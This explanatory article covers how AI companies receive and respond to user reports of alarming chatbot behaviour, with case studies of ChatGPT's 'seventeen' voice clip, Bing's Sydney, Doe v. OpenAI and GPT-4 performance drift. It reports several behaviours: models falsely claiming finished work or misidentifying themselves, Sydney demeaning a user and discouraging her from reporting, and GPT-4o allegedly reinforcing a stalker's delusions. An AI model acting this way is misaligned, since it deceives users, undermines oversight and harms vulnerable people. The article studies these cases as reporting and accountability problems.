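# How AI companies handle and describe user reports of alarming model behavior

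## What does a user see when a model misbehaves, and what does the company see?

People talk to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and increasingly give them work to do. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text they receive. Sometimes the output alarms users. Some of them write to the company, and others post a screenshot or a video. Both count as user reports, which are accounts of a model's behavior from people outside the company.

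Users report many kinds of alarming behavior. A chatbot may insult or threaten the user, claim to be conscious, or describe itself as a person in a place. Bjella (2026), in *Texas Woman Uses ChatGPT. Then She Hears Background Noise*, described a user who heard noise during a voice conversation with ChatGPT, which told her it came from "other people" in the next room. Users also commonly complain of deception, such as a system reporting that it finished a job it never started. The most serious reports concern delusion and self-harm. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, described numerous incidents in which ChatGPT models validated users' delusional thinking, and a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI after a teenage boy died by suicide.

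Agents, which are models with tools for acting on files, accounts or websites, can also cause harm by deleting or altering things their users wanted to keep. Sometimes a product seems to get worse. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that engineering missteps had led to a month of complaints about its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). A deleted file leaves a trace that someone can check, but a decline in quality may show up only across thousands of conversations, more than any single user has.

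### The "seventeen" clip

A harmless case from September 2026 shows most of the difficulties. On September 13, a video maker known as Husk posted a clip in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter E occurs in "seventeen". The right answer is four. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, Landymore (2026) recounted that the chatbot answered three, spelled the word correctly, and kept answering three despite repeated corrections. It also told Husk that its underlying model was GPT-6, OpenAI's newest generation, and "pretty much" the smartest model available.

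An OpenAI employee told Husk that this was wrong. Voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a hard question to a stronger model but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objections would not trigger that step. The employee called this a "good point".

The chatbot's mistake about itself had some basis in the product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes one model that listens and speaks at the same time, and a second that does searches and longer reasoning in the background. At launch in July, the second model was GPT-5.5. From September 9, four days before the clip, it could be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan and choice, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). GPT-6 took no part in this conversation, but a viewer could not have known that from the video.

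### What one product name covers

ChatGPT is a product, and the model is one component of it. The rest is the product layer, which is everything between the model and the user. It includes hidden instructions that the company places before the user's first message, and memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Routing software selects which model receives a message, and tools let the model search the web or run programs. The company can change any of these without changing the model.

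One model name can refer to several models. When OpenAI brought "GPT-6" to ordinary ChatGPT conversations on October 7, 2026, it gave Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers GPT-6 Sol and gave Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna. The Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Three people discussing "GPT-6" that week might have been describing three different models.

The model can also change mid-conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that sent messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Turley was writing about text conversations, but the "seventeen" clip gives some reason to doubt that kind of answer. Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT* describes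 another switch, to a smaller model that users cannot select, once they exceed their usage limit. The label on the screen does not always show what is running either. OpenAI tells subscribers that automatic reasoning may run "even while Instant remains selected" (Instant is the fast option).

Companies also change how a model behaves without changing its name. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) altered GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone "more measured and grounded". Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting in Claude Code to medium, which to a user can look the same as a worse model. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told users the company had done so because people complained about high use of tokens, the words or parts of words that models read and write.

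### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Suppose that nothing in the product changes. The same question can still produce different answers, mostly by design. For each next token the model computes a score *z* for every candidate, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ(j) exp(z(j)/T)

The software then draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring candidate. If "four" scores 2, "three" scores 1 and there are no other candidates, the wrong answer, "three", comes up about 27 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 12 percent at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the top candidate approaches 100 percent.

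Answers still differ in practice at temperature zero, where one would expect them to be identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the intentional randomness of sampling from randomness caused by the system that serves the model. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI laboratory Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

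The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions, so the scores change very slightly with how busy the server is. When two candidates are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, and the rest of the text follows the new choice. When Thinking Machines forced a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for tokens with a probability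 near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

A user who repeats a prompt and gets a worse answer therefore can't conclude that the model changed, nor can a company conclude that a report was false because it repeated the prompt and got a normal answer. If a harmful reply were as frequent as "New York City" was in that experiment, an engineer who tried the prompt 20 times would miss it about 85 percent of the time, and would need more than 370 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

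Companies also deliberately give users different versions of a product. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns each user to the current version (A) or a changed version (B), then compares results such as ratings or how often people return. Users generally do not know which group they are in. A gradual rollout also gives users different versions until it is complete. During one in October 2026, OpenAI noted that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra in a preset where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol.

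*OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that Husk had already asked GPT-Live-1 the "seventeen" question on the model's release day in July, and it answered "two". The September answer, "three", was closer. The difference could come from random sampling or from a change to the model or the product layer between July and September, and two clips aren't enough to tell which. Users often fill such gaps with folk theories, which are informal explanations of how an opaque system works.

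### Two partial views

The user has one transcript and no logs, and in a voice conversation even the transcript is less reliable than it looks. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the system has to cut overlapping speech into separate messages and keeps two versions of the result. The app displays a provisional version, in which the wording and even the speaker of the newest message can still change, while the company's analytics receive the final one. A screenshot taken before the transcript is final could therefore differ from OpenAI's own record even if the user hasn't altered it.

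The company has logs, records of which user was in which experiment, and a history of every change it made. The monitoring behind GPT-Live also allows OpenAI to "measure prevalence", meaning how common a behavior is. Such counts can be detailed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action, a difference no user could discover from inside one session.

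Overall figures can hide failures that users notice. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice and dictation. If each had one conversation, a failure that occurred in one conversation in a million would still affect 150 people a week but would hardly change an average. Before launching GPT-Live, Uberti and Malkani ran it alongside the old voice system without users hearing it. They found that dashboard totals hid individual faulty machines and that the deployed systems no longer matched the configuration the team had tested. A similar fault after launch would give some users good reason to complain while the overall figures looked normal.

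The popularity of a complaint is a poor guide to whether it deserves attention. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) accepts that the failures in Husk's videos are real, but objects that viewers take a narrow failure as proof that AI can do nothing useful. One of those videos showed voice mode failing to run a timer, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "known issue" that would take a year to fix. The company learned nothing new from that clip, but it might learn a great deal from a private message about a chatbot encouraging someone's delusion, even if the message attracted no audience.

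### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

People who handle reports use four words for what has gone wrong or could go wrong. The definitions here follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems and introduced a shared form for them.

- A **flaw** is a condition or behavior of an AI system that can break a safety, security or other policy, written or implied. This is the broadest term, and it applies whether or not anyone has come to harm.
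- A **hazard** is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers favor this word.
- A **vulnerability** has the same definition, but the word belongs to security specialists, who usually have an attacker in mind.
- An **incident** is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

If an agent sometimes deletes files outside its assigned folder, that tendency is both a flaw and a hazard. It is also a vulnerability if a stranger can trigger it by planting text on a web page that the agent reads. Once the agent deletes someone's photographs, an incident has occurred. To sort reports along these lines, the form designed by Longpre and colleagues includes questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. By this test, Husk's clip documents a flaw, but it would be hard to call what it shows an incident.

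### The path of a report

A report that runs its full course passes through eight stages, and it can stop at any of them.

1. **Notice.** The user realizes that something is wrong. A person whose delusion the chatbot supports is badly placed to do so.
2. **Report.** The user tells the company or the public. Many never do, and even specialists often do not know where to send a report.
3. **Triage.** Staff or software sort reports by seriousness, credibility and the team that should act. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the means of access and the user's location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Had Husk filled in such a form on the chatbot's word, the entry would have been "GPT-6".
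4. **Reproduction.** Someone tries to make the behavior happen again under known conditions. Rare behavior may not recur, and the original mix of memory, settings and routing may no longer exist.
5. **Diagnosis.** Engineers look for the responsible part, which may be the model, the hidden instructions, the router or a faulty server.
6. **Fix.** The company changes something, or decides that the flaw can wait. If it makes the change without any public notice, that is a quiet fix.
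7. **Public statement.** The company may acknowledge the behavior, play it down, or publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why. It may also keep silent.
8. **Database entry.** Editors or software outside the company add the case to a public collection of incidents. They can seldom count on the developer for material: Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive.

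A public post can draw a statement long before any fix, as Husk's did. Within two days, an employee had publicly given part of a diagnosis and conceded the point about passing hard questions to a stronger model. A month later, on October 15, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1. The release note lists more natural accents, new voices and a wider range of phrases to use during a search. It contains nothing about counting letters or about when the voice model should pass a question on.

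## Where do user reports go, and why do many get no answer?

Most chatbots let users complain about a reply by clicking a thumbs-down button under it. The click records the rating and the reply, normally with the surrounding conversation, and the user can add a reason or a comment. Companies use these ratings mostly in bulk, to compare versions of a product and to train later models. If the user writes nothing, a thumbs-down for a threat looks the same as one for an unhelpful recipe, and the company doesn't respond to either.

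Some programming tools have a typed command for the same purpose. In Claude Code, `/feedback` sends Anthropic a written description and the session transcript, which are most of what an engineer needs to try to reproduce the problem. The transcript can also contain an employer's private code, so many professional users have a reason not to send it.

Support desks accept messages about anything, but companies design them around accounts, and much of their work concerns lost passwords, payments and subscriptions. The first reader is often a chatbot or a junior employee with a set of prepared answers. A report of strange model behavior gets passed on only if that reader recognizes what it is.

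### Content forms and bug bounties

For more serious problems the large companies publish forms. Some belong to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security holes. Google runs its own program. Anthropic and OpenAI use outside platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and Bugcrowd also does the first sorting of OpenAI's reports. Longpre and colleagues examined four company forms between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of the survey behind their shared reporting form, FLARE-AI:

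| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI vulnerability program) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI ("Report Content") | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |

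Someone whose chatbot has been encouraging a delusion could use only the last of these. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, in which a person manipulates a model through the text it receives. Its program accepts reports of three of them and sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. OpenAI has two forms, Bugcrowd for security holes and "Report Content" for output that breaks its content rules. Anthropic's form covers security vulnerabilities in its models and services, so a user would have to report an upsetting answer through the thumbs-down button or the support desk. Anthropic also had a bounty for model safety, but only for people it invited.

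Companies have a technical reason to exclude bad output from these programs. With an ordinary security flaw, an intruder either can read a file or can't, and the same attack fails after the repair. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries has no such clear line, and Longpre and colleagues note that this makes judgments difficult. A company that paid for every bad answer would also have to pay for an almost unlimited number of them.

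Still, "Report Content", the form OpenAI offers to ordinary users, is the only one of the 12 systems in the survey with no anonymity, no route to public disclosure and no process for sharing reports with other organizations. It also collects the fewest kinds of information, so it does the least to help users describe a flaw, even though ordinary users are the least able to diagnose one themselves.

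### Public channels

Programmers can also report problems in public code repositories, websites where developers share software and list its known problems. Anthropic keeps such a list for Claude Code on GitHub, and one of the best-known complaints about the tool's decline in 2026 appeared there. Anyone can read an entry, add evidence or confirm that the same thing happened to them, so a repository is well suited to reports of faults in code but a poor place for a transcript about someone's mental health.

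People can post on social media without filling in a form or checking whether their report is in scope. Longpre and colleagues found that many people report problems there because official channels are hard to find, and that some of them publish working methods for defeating a model's safeguards before the company can respond. Social media can also get a faster answer, at least for well-known people. Husk got a public answer about the "seventeen" clip within two days, but Husk already had a large audience, which gave the clip more influence than a private message from a stranger would have.

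A journalist can ask a company's press office, whose job is to answer, and can report that the company didn't respond. But journalists need stories that are interesting and that they can verify, and a slow change in a model's quality or a distressing private conversation may not meet both requirements.

### Twelve reporting systems and one shared form

Eight of the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed belong to organizations other than the companies whose models people report. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs one. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers work together on security flaws, runs another. The other six are MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems; 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform; AVID, AIID and AIAAIC, which are public collections of AI failures; and a reporting framework from the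 OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

Of the 12, only three allow anonymous reports (Anthropic's, CERT's and AIID's). Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. The forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS).

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from safety groups, security agencies, incident databases, bounty platforms and policy bodies, and none of these groups consisted of ordinary users.

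The experts wanted conflicting things. People who send reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. Developers asked for a link to the session instead of a typed description. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system. Academics pointed out that flattery by a model can look minor in one conversation but be severe across society, so a single severity rating would be misleading.

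From the survey and the consultations, Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems:

1. Reporters cannot find the channels or tell how they work. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and even fewer knew that bodies such as CERT were an option. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous and who else would see a report.
2. The systems accept different things and sort them under different headings. A category on one form often has no equivalent on another.
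3. Forms collect inconsistent information and often miss what engineers need. Apart from the missing model versions, only CERT's and Google's forms cover whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, which recipients call critical for deciding what to handle first.
4. Reports stay where they arrive. If one attack works on five companies' models, the person who found it must fill in five forms, and a company that receives the report has a commercial reason not to warn its rivals.
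5. Some evidence is illegal to possess. This applies above all to sexual images of children, including artificial ones. AIID's was the only one of the 12 forms with guidance on them.

FLARE-AI is their attempt to solve all five with a single submission. It is an open-source website whose form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total, and the first answers determine which others appear. If a report concerns child sexual abuse material, the form stops at the first step and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the site produces a file that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can keep the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The site stores nothing by default. CERT, MITRE, AIID, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the model-hosting company Hugging Face took part in its development, and several committed to connecting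 their own systems to it.

There is little evidence for FLARE-AI so far. Security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws or companies to handle reports faster. The design lets recipients send status updates to the reporter but doesn't require them to.

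### Sydney, a complaint that stayed on the forum

In late 2020 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in India under the code name Sydney. On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta described its behavior on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting this, the chatbot replied that "no one will listen to you or believe you." It called a plan to share screenshots "futile and desperate".

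*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how a customer service representative answered a user's forum post about the chatbot. The representative was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?", referring to Microsoft's search engine. Another user on the forum wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely".

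Microsoft launched a new version of Bing in February 2023, with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Within days, users were posting hostile and bizarre conversations with it. The best known was with Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, and appeared on the paper's front page. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and insisted that he was unhappily married. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already let people outside the lab use Sydney.

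On Sunday, February 19, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining" and added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

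A count of zero complaints means little unless complaints can reach the person counting. If each forum complaint has a 5 percent chance of reaching the product team, ten complaints leave about a 60 percent chance that the team hears of none. Parakhin's first statement may well have been sincere, but it described the complaints that had arrived, and readers would naturally have taken it as an account of what had happened.

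Microsoft explained the behavior publicly on February 21, when Jordi Ribas, its vice president in charge of search and AI, wrote that "very long chat sessions" could confuse the model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". The company had already limited each conversation, at first to five exchanges. Bing now declined to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

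Gupta's thread pointed to a possible trigger besides length, the comparison with a rival robot. One exchange can't establish whether that comparison set off the hostility, but an engineer who read the thread in November could have tested the possibility before the launch.

The thread has limits as evidence. The India test used earlier models, so the February version may not have behaved the same way. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, although they closely resemble what other users later saw. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange, but it confirmed the test, and a spokesperson said that "insights" from it had informed the new Bing. That is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's zero unless the insights left out the complaints. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for failing to expect such behavior from a chatbot.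 The forum no longer exists, but the programmer Simon Willison linked to an archived copy of the thread in an update to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023).

### *Doe v. OpenAI*, a report that got one reply

On April 9, 2026, a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. The *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, supported her ex-boyfriend's belief that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. It also alleges that he used ChatGPT to produce dozens of mock psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

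Doe has not had access to his chats. Much of her lawyers' account relies on material he sent her, including his emails with OpenAI, on which he secretly copied her. Those emails are the most reliable part of the complaint because OpenAI can compare them with its own records.

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the man's account for activity it classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day and told him it would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologized and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. His paid subscription was not restored immediately, so he kept writing. One message contained a link to a "behavioral score report" on Doe, under her full name. OpenAI's Trust and Safety team, which deals with misuse, replied with advice about logging in to the right account and offered to look at a screen recording. He answered that this was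 "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he could not read them. According to the complaint, OpenAI then restored his full subscription.

On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI's support and Trust and Safety addresses herself. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and explained how they strengthened his delusions. She asked for a permanent ban and offered more documents. OpenAI replied from the support address the next day, in a message signed "Jomar" that called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said the company was "carefully reviewing the information provided". Doe alleges she never heard from OpenAI again.

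The harassment got worse, according to the complaint. On December 31 the man left a voicemail saying that Doe did not have long to avoid prison or escape "with your legs intact". Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors brought four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. Doe's lawyers at Edelson PC state in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that the court dismissed the charges and released him on April 8 because of a constitutional violation connected with his transfer out of jail.

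An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts" (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). The statement also described improvements in how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it did not mention Doe's November report.

A few days later, OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If "the situation" meant the stalking, OpenAI's claim conflicts with the email from "Jomar" five months earlier. But OpenAI may have meant only the man's release, or the demands from Doe's lawyers, who first wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that day.

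At a hearing on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh relayed a research assistant's notes from the hearing. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for all purposes would restrict speech too broadly. Volokh shared that concern about a court order, but added that the Constitution does not stop OpenAI from choosing to close an account. The speech argument therefore can't explain what the company did or failed to do in November.

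Kahn's order is temporary and does not decide who is right. Before issuing such an order, a California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm either side might suffer in the meantime. The outcome of the May 6 hearing has not been widely reported.

Edelson PC alleges that an OpenAI employee restored the account even though it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The evidence for those titles is a screenshot that the man sent to Doe around September 25, almost four weeks after the review, so it doesn't show that the reviewer could have seen them. Volokh guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, and the list of "papers" the man sent OpenAI supports that reading.

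The same theory could also explain the reinstatement in a less damning way. Writing about hundreds of millions of suffocated fetuses could conceivably have set off a filter meant for weapons. A reviewer who looked for weapons and found none would have been right to call the ban a mistake, but would have missed that the man was losing touch with reality and writing about a woman by name. This is speculation, and the chat logs could prove it wrong.

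### Why nobody writes back

The obvious explanation for unanswered reports is their volume. OpenAI's automatic response to the man's appeal mentioned a "high volume of requests". If one in 10,000 of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week sent a complaint, OpenAI would receive 15,000 complaints a week. Reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 60 full-time employees. If 15 of the complaints described a real danger, a screening process that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the rest would still produce about 150 false alarms, or ten for every real case.

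A Microsoft representative read Gupta's post and replied. Whoever or whatever wrote as "Jomar" replied to Doe within a day and called her report serious. So the volume of reports doesn't explain these two cases very well. The trouble came afterward, when the reports had to pass from whoever opened them to someone who could act on them.

At Microsoft, the representative apparently did not recognize a product that the company was testing on the public. Code names and quiet trials make this likely, and staff cannot forward a complaint about a product they have never heard of. At OpenAI, support staff may have lacked authority more than knowledge. They can call a report troubling but have no power to open another customer's account. Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI in 2025 about a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged, also got support replies that missed the point.

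Doe's report also did not fit any channel well. She was reporting another customer, not a security hole or an answer she had received. Such reports may become more common. The news site Futurism counted at least ten cases in which a chatbot had fed someone's fixation on another person and abuse, harassment or stalking followed (Dupré, *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*). A company can't close accounts solely on the word of a former partner, since a harasser could send the same email to silence a victim. But OpenAI held the conversations that could have shown who was telling the truth.

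By mid-November it also held records of a weapons alert on the man's account, an appeal, a subscription dispute, several incoherent emails and a complaint from the woman the emails were about. Staff who handled these separately might have found none of them decisive. Edelson PC argues that any meaningful review in November would have connected them. It is not publicly known whether the support desk could see the earlier ban.

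Finally, a company usually loses nothing by staying silent. A security researcher who gets no answer can publish the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up software companies' repairs. Doe could hardly have threatened to publish without exposing herself further. Laws such as Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act cover what companies must tell the authorities about serious incidents, but give the person who complained no general right to an answer.

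Doe's lawyers want the court to recognize more than a duty to reply. They rely on a California rule against exposing another person to an unreasonable risk of harm through a third person's foreseeable conduct. Under that theory, a company that received a detailed warning from a victim and did nothing could be liable. The threat of liability could also make companies more guarded in what they write. The complaint against OpenAI cites the phrase "extremely serious and troubling" as evidence that the company knew, and a cautious lawyer might therefore advise other companies to answer reports with a form letter.

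## When users say a model has changed, are they right?

In the 2010s, researchers began using the term "folk theory" for people's explanations of why Facebook showed them some friends' posts and not others'. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies the term to AI and points out that folk theories also guide how people act toward a technology. Engineers and executives can hold folk theories too, because "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, not the expertise of the person giving it.

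Folk theories can be partly true. Many people who earn money on Instagram came to believe in "shadowbanning", meaning that Instagram hid their posts from strangers without telling them. Their evidence was a sudden collapse in views and likes. Instagram said in 2018 that shadowbanning was not real. But it did hide recent posts under certain hashtags, and it used software to restrict accounts that behaved like spam. Influencers who picked the wrong hashtag could lose much of their audience without knowing why.

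The researcher Kelley Cotter interviewed 17 influencers about this dispute. Cotter's paper *Shadowbanning is not a thing* introduces the term "black box gaslighting". A black box is a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. Platforms gaslight users when they use their authority on their own algorithms to make users doubt what they know, which also makes criticism easier to dismiss.

The term needs care because a true denial can feel just like a false one to the person who receives it. Instagram's denial was poor mainly because the company offered no other explanation for the lost views, although the hidden hashtags were an obvious possible cause. More disclosure doesn't automatically help either. Instagram later introduced Account Status, which tells users about restrictions on their accounts, but a researcher whose study the London School of Economics publicized concluded that it made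 users feel "scammed and gaslit".

### Three theories about chatbots

The most common folk theory about AI is probably that the company secretly weakened the model to save money. This is plausible because large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic did lower the default effort in Claude Code, though it cited users' complaints about token use as the reason.

Another theory is that companies throttle their models at busy hours. Server load can change an answer through the rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced, but that effect should not make answers worse on average. Someone who reaches a usage limit every afternoon and then gets a smaller fallback model could also easily blame the time of day.

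Some users believe that a chatbot has a hidden self, which the company suppresses and the right conversation can awaken. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney must have made this easier to believe. The later training that makes a model polite and safe, called fine-tuning, alters the same numerical weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. It is not a removable filter over a neutral core, a related misconception that Lin discusses. A user who coaxes out a strange character has found one of many that the model can produce, and the user's own messages helped produce it. Belief in a hidden self may also keep reports from reaching the company, because people who think they have freed a mind have no reason to report a flaw.

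People also disagree about whom to blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. Participants variously blamed the company, the model or the user for the manipulative replies. They often missed subtle manipulation, such as flattery, especially when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgment. Users who blame themselves are presumably less likely to complain.

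### The dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By July, users had been complaining for months on Reddit and OpenAI's developer forum that its reasoning had got worse. VentureBeat quoted a paying subscriber who said the model had gone from "a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". Forum members guessed that OpenAI had changed the learning algorithm, the training data or the infrastructure.

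On July 13 Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, tweeted, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He said each new version was smarter than the last, and his "current hypothesis" was that people who use the model more heavily notice problems they had missed before. He also asked for examples. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*, a user sent one in which GPT-4 got the answer right only on its second try, and Welinder called that a bug. He gave no data for his hypothesis, so it was also a folk theory, although he was much better placed than users to check it.

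*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared within a week and compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions to programmers as snapshots, which are dated versions that the vendor says will not change. The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March* reported the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 recognized 97.6 percent of prime numbers in March and 2.4 percent in June.

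In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the study's test was prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers without small factors. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", but neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguished capability from behavior. A model gets its capabilities from its first, very expensive round of training, which companies do not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can change which capabilities show up in answers. In their view, the study had found changed behavior but no evidence of lost capability.

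Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the study, adding composite numbers and more tasks. These are the revised results for GPT-4:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
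| Questions that require several searches | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The new prime-number score may not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though it appears to. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, end in an even digit or a 5, so they are easy to spot. If the March version still recognized 97.6 percent of the primes, an overall score of 84 percent means that it got about 70 percent of the composites right. It could have scored nearly as well by answering "composite" for numbers ending in an even digit or a 5 and "prime" for the rest. However, Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked eight of its answers by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

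The happy number results are harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Asking the March version to work step by step raised its score from 27.0 to 83.6 percent. The same request raised the June version's score only from 32.0 to 35.2 percent, because it skipped the steps and gave only an answer. The June version may still have had the capability, but a user who typed the same request as before no longer benefited from it.

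The code results show that a product can get better and worse at the same time. The June version put formatting marks around its code even when the prompt asked for code only, which broke programs that ran its output directly. With those marks removed, more of the code was correct than in March. A programmer who pasted the code by hand might have noticed an improvement while another programmer's software stopped working.

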